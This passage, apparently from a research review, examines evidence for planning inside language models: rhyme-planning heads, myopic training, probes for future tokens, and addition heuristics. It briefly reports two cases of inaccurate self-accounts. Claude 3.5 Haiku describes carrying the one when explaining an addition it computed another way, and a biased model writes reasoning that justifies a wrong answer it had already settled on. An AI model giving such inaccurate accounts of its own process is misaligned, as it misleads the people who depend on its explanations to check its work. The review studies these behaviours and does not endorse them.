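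Jacopin reports that none of those five rhyming heads is among the ten heads most involved in recalling facts, and takes this as evidence that the two tasks use different parts of the network. This is weak evidence, because five heads and ten heads picked at random from 512 would have none in common about 91% of the time. For individual prompts, the ten most important rhyming heads included up to three of the ten factual heads, compared with an average of 0.2 expected by chance. For one rhyme, the most important head was also the most important for recalling facts. If anything, these overlaps suggest that the two tasks share more heads than unrelated tasks would.

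It's also doubtful that this experiment concerns planning. The prompts contained the whole last line except its final word, so in "And found a hidden passage" the model had only to supply "passage". The intervention worked best at the last token before that word. A revised version of the paper, from July 2026, reports that the same intervention at the newline has no effect in these models. They seem to choose the rhyme only when they reach the end of the line, though the choice may happen in an early layer.

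The results for features and layers are rougher still. Jacopin searched a transcoder with 425,984 features for Gemma and found that 98 of them, about 0.02%, stood for English words and fell into rhyming groups. Those features also serve as ordinary vocabulary. The intact model rhymed in only two of ten couplets, compared with eight when the last two of its 26 layers were skipped and none when the last four were skipped. Layers 22 and 23 therefore appear to matter, but the intact model's low score makes it hard to know what skipping layers does.

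Shares of around 1% for individual tasks do not limit the total share of heads used for planning, because other tasks may use other heads if planning is piecemeal. Thirty kinds of planning that each used a separate 1% of the heads would together use 30%, or much less if they shared heads.

### Work done for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) studied planning without having to find a planner inside the model. The activations at each token help to predict the next one, but attention also makes them available at later tokens. They could be useful there for two reasons. The model may do computation at one token that only helps with later ones, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Or the features that help most with the current prediction may also happen to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs.

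Ordinary training encourages both. If θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at token i, and ℓ_j for the loss on the prediction it makes at token j, the gradient is

∇L = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. Those with j > i change what the model computes at token i to improve later predictions, and thereby produce pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained some models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read everything it computed at earlier tokens, but it isn't trained to prepare that material for later use. The resulting increase in loss is called the myopia gap.

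They first tried this on an artificial task where preparation helps. The model receives a series of numbers x and must sometimes output the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each token and store it. Ordinary models learned to do this even when the sum was needed at only one position in a hundred, so about 90% of the stored values went unused. Myopic models did little better than a model that always answered zero.

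On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2 from scratch:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current token, but reading an ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to activations at earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap, the difference in loss between the myopic and ordinary models, is 0.12. The geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 3.8% for the ordinary model and 3.3% for the myopic one. Access to earlier tokens reduces the loss by 2.05, from 5.33 to 3.28. About 6% of that reduction depends on training the model to prepare for later tokens. The other 94% can come from breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the current token that also help predict later ones. The myopic model was slightly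 better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, when there was little earlier computation to draw on, but fell behind as the text went on.

The third model in the table can use all its capacity for the current prediction, because another model has already done the preparing. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model only slightly less accurate on the current one. This difference doesn't translate directly into a share of parameters, because loss falls slowly as networks grow. Freeing a noticeable fraction of a network might also lower the loss by only 0.02.

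In a second set of models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger models. But these models had gone through ordinary training before the myopic training, so some of the gap could come from disrupting computations that the larger models had learned to rely on. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

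The myopia gap includes some work that isn't planning, such as storing a sine, and misses some planning. A model that represents "accountant" to choose "an" improves its current prediction, so myopic training could also produce that plan. A "rabbit" feature on a newline is a better candidate for pre-caching, since it probably does little to predict the first word of the next line. So the 6% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much a small language model depends on planning.

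How far ahead models prepare seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes carried about later tokens. On text from an artificial grammar, the codes carried the most information about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task where the model had to work out the route in advance, they also carried comparatively much information about distant tokens.

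A model's activations can contain information about its future output without that information affecting the output. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict features of a model's answer before the model had written it, and they worked better on larger models within the same family. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* repeated part of this with stories that each model had to continue by introducing an animal. A probe predicted the animal with fairly good accuracy in some models. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original usually stayed the same, which means the probe was mostly not detecting a plan stored at that token.

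### Adding without planning

Language models use heuristics for some tasks that seem to need a systematic procedure. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and for a total near 92. Another looks up the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

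These pathways each supply part of the same answer, so the model doesn't have to represent alternative answers and choose among them. Addition is therefore a case where heuristics work well without a planner.

They are also more general than the word "heuristic" might suggest. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which meant adding 36 to the year before the journal's founding, a year ending in 9. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features that add 4 and 5 supply an intermediate result, which the model uses to reach 27.

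A heuristic that works in so many places would be hard for a planner to displace. The heuristic receives gradients from all of them, as a shared pathway does in the neural race, and deleting it would save little because other computations depend on it. Training also left two coexisting routes to an answer in the same model. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route goes through Texas to Austin, while a shortcut goes straight from Dallas to Austin.

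### What each figure measures

Few of these results are estimates of resource share or control share as they stand, and some are neither:

| Result | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that carry a rhyme (Maar and colleagues) | 0.3% of heads | Resource share of one part of one planner |
| Steering effect those heads recover (Maar and colleagues) | 59–93% | Whether they are sufficient to pass on a plan |
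| Heads that respond to a changed rhyme (Jacopin) | 1–1.4% of heads | Resource share of a circuit that may not plan |
| Correct articles that could depend on a plan (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*) | At most 23% | Upper limit on control share in one task |
| Benefit of earlier tokens that needs preparation (Wu and colleagues) | 6% | Control share of work for later tokens, planned or not |
| Lines that end in an injected word (Lindsey and colleagues) | 70% | Whether a plan can affect the text |

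The figures come from different models and tasks, so a resource share in one row isn't comparable with a control share in another. The 23% is also specific to its test set. Most tokens in ordinary English text are not articles, and a model can predict many of the articles from the preceding words without planning the next word.

### Planning in written reasoning

All of this concerns planning that a model does without writing it down. A model that writes out its reasoning is not bound by the depth limit of a single pass. It can write a plan in one sentence, work out the consequences in the next and discard the plan in a third.

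When a model plans in writing, the share of its forward passes spent on planning can rise without any change to its weights. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, 1,400 of which compare possible plans, and then a 100-token answer, two-thirds of its passes go to planning. Those passes may use the same parameters as any other writing, and each may rely mostly on heuristics for what a sensible next step looks like. In that case, the model has no compact planning circuit that could grow and displace other circuits, because its planning depends on the text and the heuristics together.

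Extra steps do not seem to help equally with everything that planning involves. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates two abilities in models' performance on planning problems. It calls one operational ability. The other, structural enumeration, is the ability to explore the many combinations of states that a problem allows. The paper estimates how each changes with model size and with two prompts that have the model work in writing:

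| Change | Operational ability | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad for working | +1.97 | −1.19 |

If models used the extra passes to search exhaustively, we would expect the largest gain on enumeration, but there was none. This is consistent with a planner that uses learned judgement to pick a few candidates to follow, much like the modest planner that emerged from the exchange between Vendrov and johnswentworth. But the result is based on how well models solved the problems, so it cannot show how they spent their steps. A model might spend most of its reasoning on enumeration and still do it badly.

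Text that compares options also doesn't always determine which one the model chooses. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased a model towards a wrong answer, and the model often wrote reasoning that justified it. The answer was apparently determined before the reasoning began. Counting the tokens that discuss alternatives would then overstate how much the written plan affects the answer. It would be better to change a step in the reasoning and measure how often the final answer changes as a result.

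The kind of training may matter as much as the number of steps. In ordinary pre-training, the model always receives the true text so far, even after a wrong prediction. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", it still sees "an" at the next token, so the mistake doesn't affect anything that follows. A model that trains on its own output, as in many forms of reinforcement learning, has to continue from "a". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that such models may face more pressure to plan.

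Comparisons between models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches them to follow requests, give mixed support. Maar and colleagues found that the tuned models generally rhymed better and showed more planning. In the Qwen-3 family, however, the base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while only the tuned ones learned to choose "is" reliably when one animal was left. The base models could already work out the number, even after the wrong verb, but they lacked the connection from the number to the verb that comes before it. In that task, tuning seems to have taught the models to plan using knowledge they already had, which could raise a planner's control share considerably while adding very little to its size.
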